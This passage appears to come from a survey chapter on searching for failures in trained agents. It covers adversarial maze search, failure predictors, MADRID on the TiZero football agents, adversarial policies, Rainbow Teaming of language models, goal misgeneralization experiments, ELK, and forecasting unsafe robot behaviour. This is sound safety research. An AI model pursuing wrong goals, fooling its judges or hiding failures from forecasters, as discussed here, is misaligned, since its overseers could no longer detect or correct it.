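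Random defenders are much weaker than a finished agent, and 14-step episodes leave less time for tactics than the 83-step episodes in the main experiment. So the comparison is better evidence about easy opponents than about fixed ones. But a finished agent with one easy weakness could have the same effect, so a tester who wants to find several weaknesses has to build variety into the search.

### Simple mazes that defeat a good navigator

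Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, searched for mazes that defeat agents whose average performance matches that of people. The agent sees the three-dimensional mazes in first person. The search's only objective was a low return for the agent. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe the method as derivative-free optimization. The program tries different maze structures and uses the agent's scores to guide the next changes, so it doesn't need gradients from the agent's network.

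Random sampling almost never produced a maze where the agent usually failed, but the search found mazes where the agent failed nearly every time. The agent kept failing after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing a wall can't block a route or make the shortest one longer, so the agent wasn't failing because the mazes were too complicated.

The failures also carried over to other agents, including some with significantly different network architectures. The likely cause is something the agents share, such as the mazes they trained on. This fits Ruderman and colleagues' suspicion that the usual training distribution might contain important biases. As long as the level space contains no impossible levels, a search for low return can find such shared failures, which PAIRED would miss because it compares two agents.

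It is hard to tell what kind of failure these are. The agents could navigate complicated mazes, so they probably did not lack navigation skill in general. They might have learned a way of exploring that only works among many walls, which would be a narrower gap in skill, or they might have learned to seek some feature that usually lies near the goal. Ruderman and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to generalize, which covers both possibilities. To tell them apart, a tester would have to watch where the agent goes in the simplified mazes and then move whatever it seems to be heading for.

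### Predicting failures from weaker versions

A search guided by scores needs some levels to score worse than others. If the agent fails once in 100,000 episodes and the only signal is whether it failed, almost every level tested gets the same score. Random testing is little help, because if an agent fails once in N episodes on average, N random episodes have a 37% chance of including no failures, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3N episodes.

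Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, got around this by learning from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They tested a simulated racing car, where a failure is any collision with a wall, and a simulated humanoid body, where a failure is a fall. The starting conditions are the shape of the track and the humanoid's initial pose. The search works as follows:

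1. During training, the program records each starting condition, how far training has progressed, how much random noise it is adding to the agent's actions, and whether the agent fails.
2. A second network learns to predict failure from these records. The researchers leave out the start of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. To test the finished agent, the program draws 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses at random and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
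4. It runs the agent there. If the agent doesn't fail, the program draws a new set and tries again.

The table shows how many episodes each search needed, on average, to find one failure. The figures are medians over five agents.

| Search | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Replaying failures from training | No usable failures | 10,000 |
| Failure predictor | 5 | 33 |

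The median saving per agent was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. With the time to train the predictor included, the search was still 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. Random testing of the humanoid would need over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding a single failure, more than the agent needed for all its training.

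The middle row is relevant to using a replay buffer as a record of an agent's weaknesses. Replaying old failures is very easy, and for the humanoid it was about ten times as efficient as random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle every starting pose it had failed from in training, and it still fell from others. The driving agents had trained on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, so fewer than 20 of the recorded tracks could have come up in the test, and the finished agents didn't crash on any of them. The predictor did better because it could generalize from old failures to new starting conditions.

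This approach assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. They did not test whether failures carried over to separately trained agents. For the corner mouse, the assumption is plausible if the training records include mazes with the cheese elsewhere, because earlier versions probably missed the cheese there too. But the search draws only from a fixed distribution of starting conditions, so it would not help with the original CoinRun.

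The reported failures look like a lack of skill, since the humanoid falls over and the car hits a wall. The car's failure is slightly less clear because its reward rises with speed. It may crash because it can't judge a bend or because it puts too much weight on speed, and the program records a 1 in either case.

#### From finding failures to estimating how common they are

A search finds failures much more often than they occur in use, so a raw count of them would overstate the risk. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling. The program draws levels at random but tests only some of them. It accepts a level with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate, which gives the least noisy estimate if the predictions are right. It then gives less weight to failures in levels that it was more likely to accept:

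estimated failure rate = (average acceptance probability ÷ number of tests) × sum of (1 ÷ acceptance probability) over the failures

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and the corner mouse fails in all of those and nowhere else. The program accepts these mazes with a probability of 0.9 and ordinary ones with a probability of 0.1. The average acceptance probability is then:

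0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108

Among 120 tested mazes, about 10 would have the cheese away from the corner, compared with about one in a random sample of the same size. With 10 failures, the estimate is:

(0.108 ÷ 120) × (10 ÷ 0.9) = 0.01

For the humanoid, failure rates estimated with the predictor reliably came within a factor of three of the true rate after 15,000 episodes, while random testing needed 510,000. For driving, the numbers were 750 and 11,000. The method is weak when the predictor assigns a very low probability to a kind of failure that does occur. The program would seldom test the levels where it happens, so a short test would usually underestimate the risk.

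Uesato and colleagues also used the estimates to choose among 50 saved versions of a humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen by testing with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version was not necessarily the most reliable.

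### Football positions that TiZero handles badly

In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, a search method designed to find a varied set of football situations in which a trained team plays badly. They tested it on TiZero, a set of agents trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side football in the simulator Google Research Football. TiZero controls ten players, and the game controls the goalkeeper.

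A level is a list of starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. To score it, MADRID compares TiZero with a reference policy. One team always plays TiZero's policy. The other plays the reference policy in some runs and TiZero's in others. The side under comparison gets 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps:

regret estimate = reference policy's result against TiZero − TiZero's result against itself

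If the reference policy scores and TiZero doesn't, the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1. If TiZero also concedes, the estimate is 1 − (−1) = 2.

The 51 reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three hand-programmed bots. The archive divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts and keeps the best level for each combination of cell and reference policy, which gives 160 × 51 = 8,160 slots. In each iteration, MADRID picks a stored level, shifts the ball and players slightly at random, and estimates the new level's regret from four repetitions. The new level goes into the archive if its slot is empty or holds a level with lower estimated regret. Because each slot holds only one level, one very bad position near the penalty area can't displace failures elsewhere on the pitch.

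A run took 5,000 iterations, or about eight and a half days. On random levels, average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was better than the reference policies. On about 90% of MADRID's levels, the nominally weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. A version that kept the archive but drew every new level from scratch did almost as well at first and then fell behind, so editing stored levels helped.

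Some of these scores are probably too high. Even a shot from the edge of the penalty area can turn out differently each time, and each score averages only four repetitions. If two policies each score half the time from some position and never concede, the true regret is 0, but the estimate would reach 0.5 or more in about 14% of evaluations. Because each slot keeps the highest score so far, lucky results tend to accumulate. A tester should rerun the stored levels many times before drawing conclusions from them.

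The failure predictor from Uesato and colleagues relies on earlier versions of an agent failing in similar places to the final agent, whereas MADRID, from Samvelyan and colleagues, relies on at least one earlier version, or a bot, doing better than the final agent. If its only references were saved versions of TiZero, MADRID would miss any fault that TiZero had throughout training.

The hand-programmed bots help with this. All three consistently passed to better-placed teammates, which TiZero tended not to do. In levels found with the bots, TiZero's most common failure was hesitating before shooting. For the corner mouse, the reference could be a simple program that walks to the cheese. The designer can write this program without guessing the proxy goal, because it only needs to pursue the true goal. Writing a reference is much harder when no simple program can do the task.

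Samvelyan and colleagues did not report testing whether other football agents failed in the same positions.

### Sorting TiZero's failures

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the highest-ranked levels and described 11 kinds of failure. They call these tactical or strategic errors and do not separate missing skill from wrong goals. Going by their descriptions, seven look like capability failures:

- passing to players who are clearly offside
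- failing to tackle opponents who move slowly with the ball
- shooting from a narrow angle
- shooting while sprinting
- defending along a poor line and leaving room for a shot
- waiting too long before shooting
- running back and forth aimlessly with the ball

The other four are harder to place. The explanations and tests in the table are possibilities that the study did not check:

| What TiZero did | As missing skill | As a wrong goal | A possible test |
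|---|---|---|---|
| Shot into its own goal | It misread which way it was attacking | It shoots at whichever goal is near | Move the ball towards the other end in small steps |
| Kept the ball when a teammate was better placed | It couldn't judge the teammate's chances | It prefers to carry the ball forward itself | Leave the teammate completely unmarked |
| Ran back as a team while the ball was near the opponents' goal | It mistook the situation for an attack on its own goal | It puts its defensive formation ahead of scoring | Move only the opposing attackers |
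| Turned away from a ball it could have reached | It misjudged who would get there first | It prefers to hold its position | Move the ball closer to the attacker |

TiZero's own goals seem more likely to come from misreading an unusual position than from pursuing the wrong objective. TiZero wins ordinary matches, so it can't be aiming for its own goal in general. MADRID starts from random placements, and many of its positions may never occur in a real match. The own goals do resemble a wrong objective more than the other failures do, because the team acts purposefully and gets the worst possible result.

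None of the 11 is a clear case of goal misgeneralization, but that doesn't show that TiZero has no wrong goals. The search varied only the positions of the players and the ball, and Samvelyan and colleagues chose examples by regret without running probes. The archive also separates levels by where the ball starts, not by fault, so a single habit, such as TiZero's constant sprinting, could fill slots for many ball positions.

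Other failures don't fit either category well. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) trained opponents against fixed agents in simulated contests. The opponents won reliably after less than 3% as much training as the victims had received, with behaviour that looked almost random. They won by creating observations that pushed activity in the victim's network out of its usual range. The victim may show neither its skills nor its goal against such an opponent, even if it still has both in ordinary contests. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a similar attack on the Go program KataGo, in which the attacker won more than 97% of its games even though amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

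### Low return, regret and a judge

These searches found different failures partly because they had different objectives. The table applies their objectives, along with a judge that rates behaviour, to five invented situations in a maze with a flower bed, where flattening the flowers does not affect the reward.

| Situation | Low return | True regret | Regret against a similarly trained agent | Judge told to look for wrong goals and damage |
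|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mouse gets lost in a solvable maze | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it if the other agent succeeds | Should ignore it |
| The mouse goes to the empty corner | Finds it | Finds it | Misses it if the other agent does the same | May flag it |
| Walls surround the cheese | Finds it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Should ignore it |
| The mouse tramples the flowers and reaches the cheese by the fastest route | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May flag it |
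| The mouse reaches the cheese by the fastest route and does no damage | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Should ignore it |

The fourth row shows what a judge adds. Regret only detects faults that lower the reward, so an agent that gets the best possible return in an unacceptable way has zero regret. A judge can also look at the whole path instead of a single number, and could notice that the mouse walked straight to the corner and stopped there. That would help the tester identify the kind of failure, which regret doesn't reveal.

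Searches for failures in language models often need a judge because a conversation has no obvious equivalent of a goal scored. Mikayel Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, moves from football to language models with a method called Rainbow Teaming. Instead of player positions, the method searches for prompts, using evolutionary search to produce a varied set that draws undesirable answers from a model. It uses a preference model to judge the answers instead of calculating regret. The thesis applies the method to safety, question answering and cybersecurity, and reports that it was used to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

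With a judge, nobody needs to know the best achievable return, but someone still has to decide what the judge should look for. If its instructions mention only dangerous advice, it may pass a harmless but deceptive answer. Deciding what the judge should look for is similar to choosing which factors a level generator can change, except that it concerns behaviour.

Judges also make mistakes, which matter more in a search for rare failures. Suppose one scenario in a thousand contains real misconduct, and a judge catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 scenarios, it would flag about 10 correctly and 200 wrongly, so only about one flag in 20 would be right. A search that keeps and edits the highest-rated scenarios makes this worse, because it can end up producing scenarios that fool the judge. Lucky shots in MADRID's archive cause a similar problem, but rerunning a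 football position averages out luck, while a judge with a consistent bias will repeat its mistake.

People can check a sample of the ratings. A second judge from a different source can also help, because two similar language models may make the same mistakes.

Even a correct rating of what the model did doesn't establish what it was trying to do. A harmful answer might come from a model that misunderstood the question, was confused by a misleading prompt, or was competently pursuing something its developers didn't want. To distinguish these cases, the tester can treat the prompt as a failing level and change one feature at a time. If the model still gives the harmful answer after the tester removes the confusing wording, confusion is a less likely explanation. If the answer changes only when the tester removes a particular incentive from the scenario, that is some evidence that the model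 was responding to it.

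## Two-object mazes: preferences that the reward does not test

A tester can study what an agent tracks without first deciding which behaviour counts as a failure. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach a coloured shape. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first, using neither regret nor a judge.

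### The test

Each maze has 8 by 8 squares, and each square has a 20% chance of being a wall. A training maze contains one goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring) give 12 possible goals. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -0.1 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps.

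Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black goal. This gave them 108 agents, made up of 12 originals and 96 copies. To develop a model that predicts preferences, they added 190 agents, using mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object with no effect on the reward.

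The test added a colour and two shapes that had never appeared on a training goal. The resulting 24 objects form 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Training on a single object gave the agents no reason to behave consistently with two, so they could have wandered about or picked a different object each time.

### From choices to scores

To check for consistency, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players:

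chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

Reaching neither object counts as a third competitor, with a score of 0. Suppose an agent trained on the red cross plays 100 episodes with a blue cross and a red plus. It reaches the blue cross first in 70, the red plus first in 20 and neither in 10. These results give scores of 338 for the blue cross and 120 for the red plus.

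Some set of scores will always fit a single pair, so the test is whether one set fits all the pairs. If the same agent's score for the red plus is 100 points above its score for a black ring, its score for the blue cross should be 318 points above the ring's, and it should choose the cross over the ring 86% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred the cross to the plus, the plus to the ring and the ring to the cross.

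Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average, the scores correctly identified the more popular object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points, so accuracy over all pairs would be lower. The agents had fairly stable preferences, even among objects that had never earned them a reward.

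### Shapes, colours and old goals

Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses attracted the agents most, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, attracted them least. But these preferences varied with the goal. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

An earlier experiment had found the opposite. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it seemed to follow colour rather than shape.

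Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that result by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They noticed that shrinking the original images for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about 20% of the time. After they removed this difference, most agents still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line while others still preferred the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. An image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, and the agents had apparently learned to find the yellow line through different colour channels.

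Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so any one agent's preferences might change if they trained it again. Their averages over many agents are more reliable. Accidental contact can also make a preference look weaker than it is. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so in their small mazes an 80–20 split could reflect a complete preference.

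Brown and Young also found that goals from early training persisted. An agent trained first to reach a blue diamond and then to reach a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. The second stage did not penalize these preferences, since its mazes contained nothing blue and no diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the new shape gained much less value than it would have otherwise. In these cases, reversing their order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

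### Predicting a preference from training history

Brown and Young's model, latent policy gradients, predicts these preferences without running the agent. It uses ten numbers to describe an agent, as many as there are colours and shapes, and calculates each object's value from them. It then simulates training by adjusting the numbers until the goal object reaches a set value. Objects that resemble the goal also gain value, and a table fitted to the experimental data determines how much. A second stage of training starts from the first stage's final numbers, so old preferences can survive.

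With the published settings, the model gives an agent trained only on the red cross a value of 0.57 for a blue cross, −1.02 for a red plus and 0 for reaching neither. The predicted chance that it reaches the blue cross is:

e^0.57 ÷ (e^0.57 + e^(−1.02) + 1) ≈ 0.57

The chance for the red plus is about 0.12.

The model has 57 settings, which all 298 agents share. When Brown and Young fitted them only to agents with one stage of training, the model still predicted the choices of agents with two stages fairly well. Its average error, the distance between predicted and observed probabilities, was 0.19. A version that considered only the last stage had an error of 0.26, and treating all three outcomes as equally likely gave 0.38. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.20, so order matters less overall than the individual cases suggest.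 These results come from one kind of maze, one network design and one training algorithm.

### Why regret misses these preferences

A regret search would overlook most of these preferences, because the reward gives no basis for calling them right or wrong. As an illustration, suppose that an agent trained on the red cross always walks straight to the blue cross when the other object is a red plus. Both are six steps away, and touching either ends the episode. Reaching an object that earns the reward gives a return of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Reaching one that doesn't gives −6 × 0.1 = −0.6. The agent's regret then depends on what the designer wanted:

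| What the designer wanted | Return for the blue cross | Return for the red plus | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses of any colour | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Red objects of any shape | −0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Only red crosses | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The agent does the same thing in every row. In training, the goal was always both red and a cross, so the training reward doesn't determine which row is correct. A program that applied that reward literally would use the last row and find no regret.

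The search could also favor mazes where the agent reaches neither object over mazes that reveal a preference. Under the last row's reward, an agent that wandered for all 200 steps would have a return of −20 and a regret of 19.4. If the red plus were closer than the blue cross, walking to the cross would produce a little regret, but only because the walk is longer.

In Brown and Young's test, each object appears in 23 of the 276 pairs, so the other 253 don't include the agent's most recent goal.

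Regret works much better when one of the objects is the current goal. Take the agent that learned to reach the blue diamond and then the red cross, and put both objects in a maze, again six steps away. Suppose it goes to the diamond in 40% of its attempts. Its average return is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.6) = 0.06

so its regret is 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. The reward now makes the old preference a mistake. A regret search that could add a second object to the maze might find this mistake, and further training might correct it.

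Whether a preference is a fault can depend on a decision the designer has not yet made. Langosco and colleagues count their agent's choice of the gem as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than gems. Once the designer decides, they can extend the reward to the new mazes or give a judge suitable instructions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their theorems about minimax regret that the reward is already correct in such levels.

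A search could instead look for mazes where agents with equally good training records make different choices. It would need no reward in the new mazes, and it would have found the split over the green line. But it would miss any preference that all the agents share.

### Training that fits more than one goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* formally defines this kind of ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every condition available in training. Mazes that contain only a red cross are ambiguous between reaching crosses and reaching red objects.

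The paper's lemma applies to training methods that might produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Suppose the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another goal, and every policy that is optimal for the other goal does very badly on the intended one under some new conditions. Such a method might then produce an agent with the wrong goal.

The proof uses a hypothetical agent that pursues the other goal perfectly everywhere. In training, its behaviour is also optimal for the intended goal, so the method provides no basis for rejecting it. Under the new conditions, the agent competently pursues the wrong goal. As in the original CoinRun, a regret search can't expose such an agent until someone adds levels where the two goals require different behaviour.

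The lemma shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some optimal agents than others. Brown and Young's results suggest that agents learn certain preferences more often, and that researchers can partly predict which.

Adding levels that separate the goals also helps only if someone can reward the right behaviour in them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system learns to judge whether code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the system could learn to predict either whether the code works or what the engineer would say. These goals lead to different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice, but the engineer can't label those cases correctly. This is an instance of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it knows,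 even when people can't check the answer.

### Environments that are too dangerous to run

In other cases, people could recognize the failure but can't risk causing it. The LessWrong post *goal misgeneralization is elk hard* considers a way to search for this kind of goal misgeneralization without ever running the agent in the dangerous environment. One model predicts what the agent would do there, and a classifier checks the prediction for signs of a wrong goal. If the classifier finds any, training penalizes the agent, and the process repeats.

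The classifier's only input is the forecast. If the forecasting model consistently omits evidence of a wrong goal, training hides the failure without fixing it. The search therefore needs a trustworthy report of something nobody can safely observe, which the post identifies as the same difficulty as in ELK.

This is a good objection to that scheme, but it doesn't establish the claim in the title. In computer science, calling a problem "ELK-hard" would normally mean that solving it would also solve ELK. The post argues something closer to the reverse, that this scheme needs a solution to ELK. It asserts that any successful method would need such a trusted report, but it doesn't rule out methods that prevent the wrong goal from forming.

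A tester can sometimes run the real agent in a simulated world, and then has to forecast only the world's response, not the agent's decisions. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes tests like this, with scenes generated by a video model. In one, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, it closed a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. The researchers recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

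So people can check a forecasting model wherever they can build a safe replica. But these checks covered failures that the model had predicted. They don't measure how often it predicts safe behaviour when the robot would do harm, which is the error the post is about.

Even an honest forecast has limits if it relies only on past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study agents that choose whatever their internal model of the world predicts is best. They assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's actions in the environment where people have observed the agent. In their example, a medical AI system has learned to choose between two treatments, and its patients then start taking a second drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything observers have seen but predict that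 opposite treatments are best, so the observers can't tell which treatment the system will choose.

In other cases, Bellot and colleagues can prove that an agent will not take a particular action. That may be all a tester needs if the action is the dangerous one. But such proofs tend to be harder to get when the new conditions were rare in the observed data, and conditions too dangerous to test will often be rare there.
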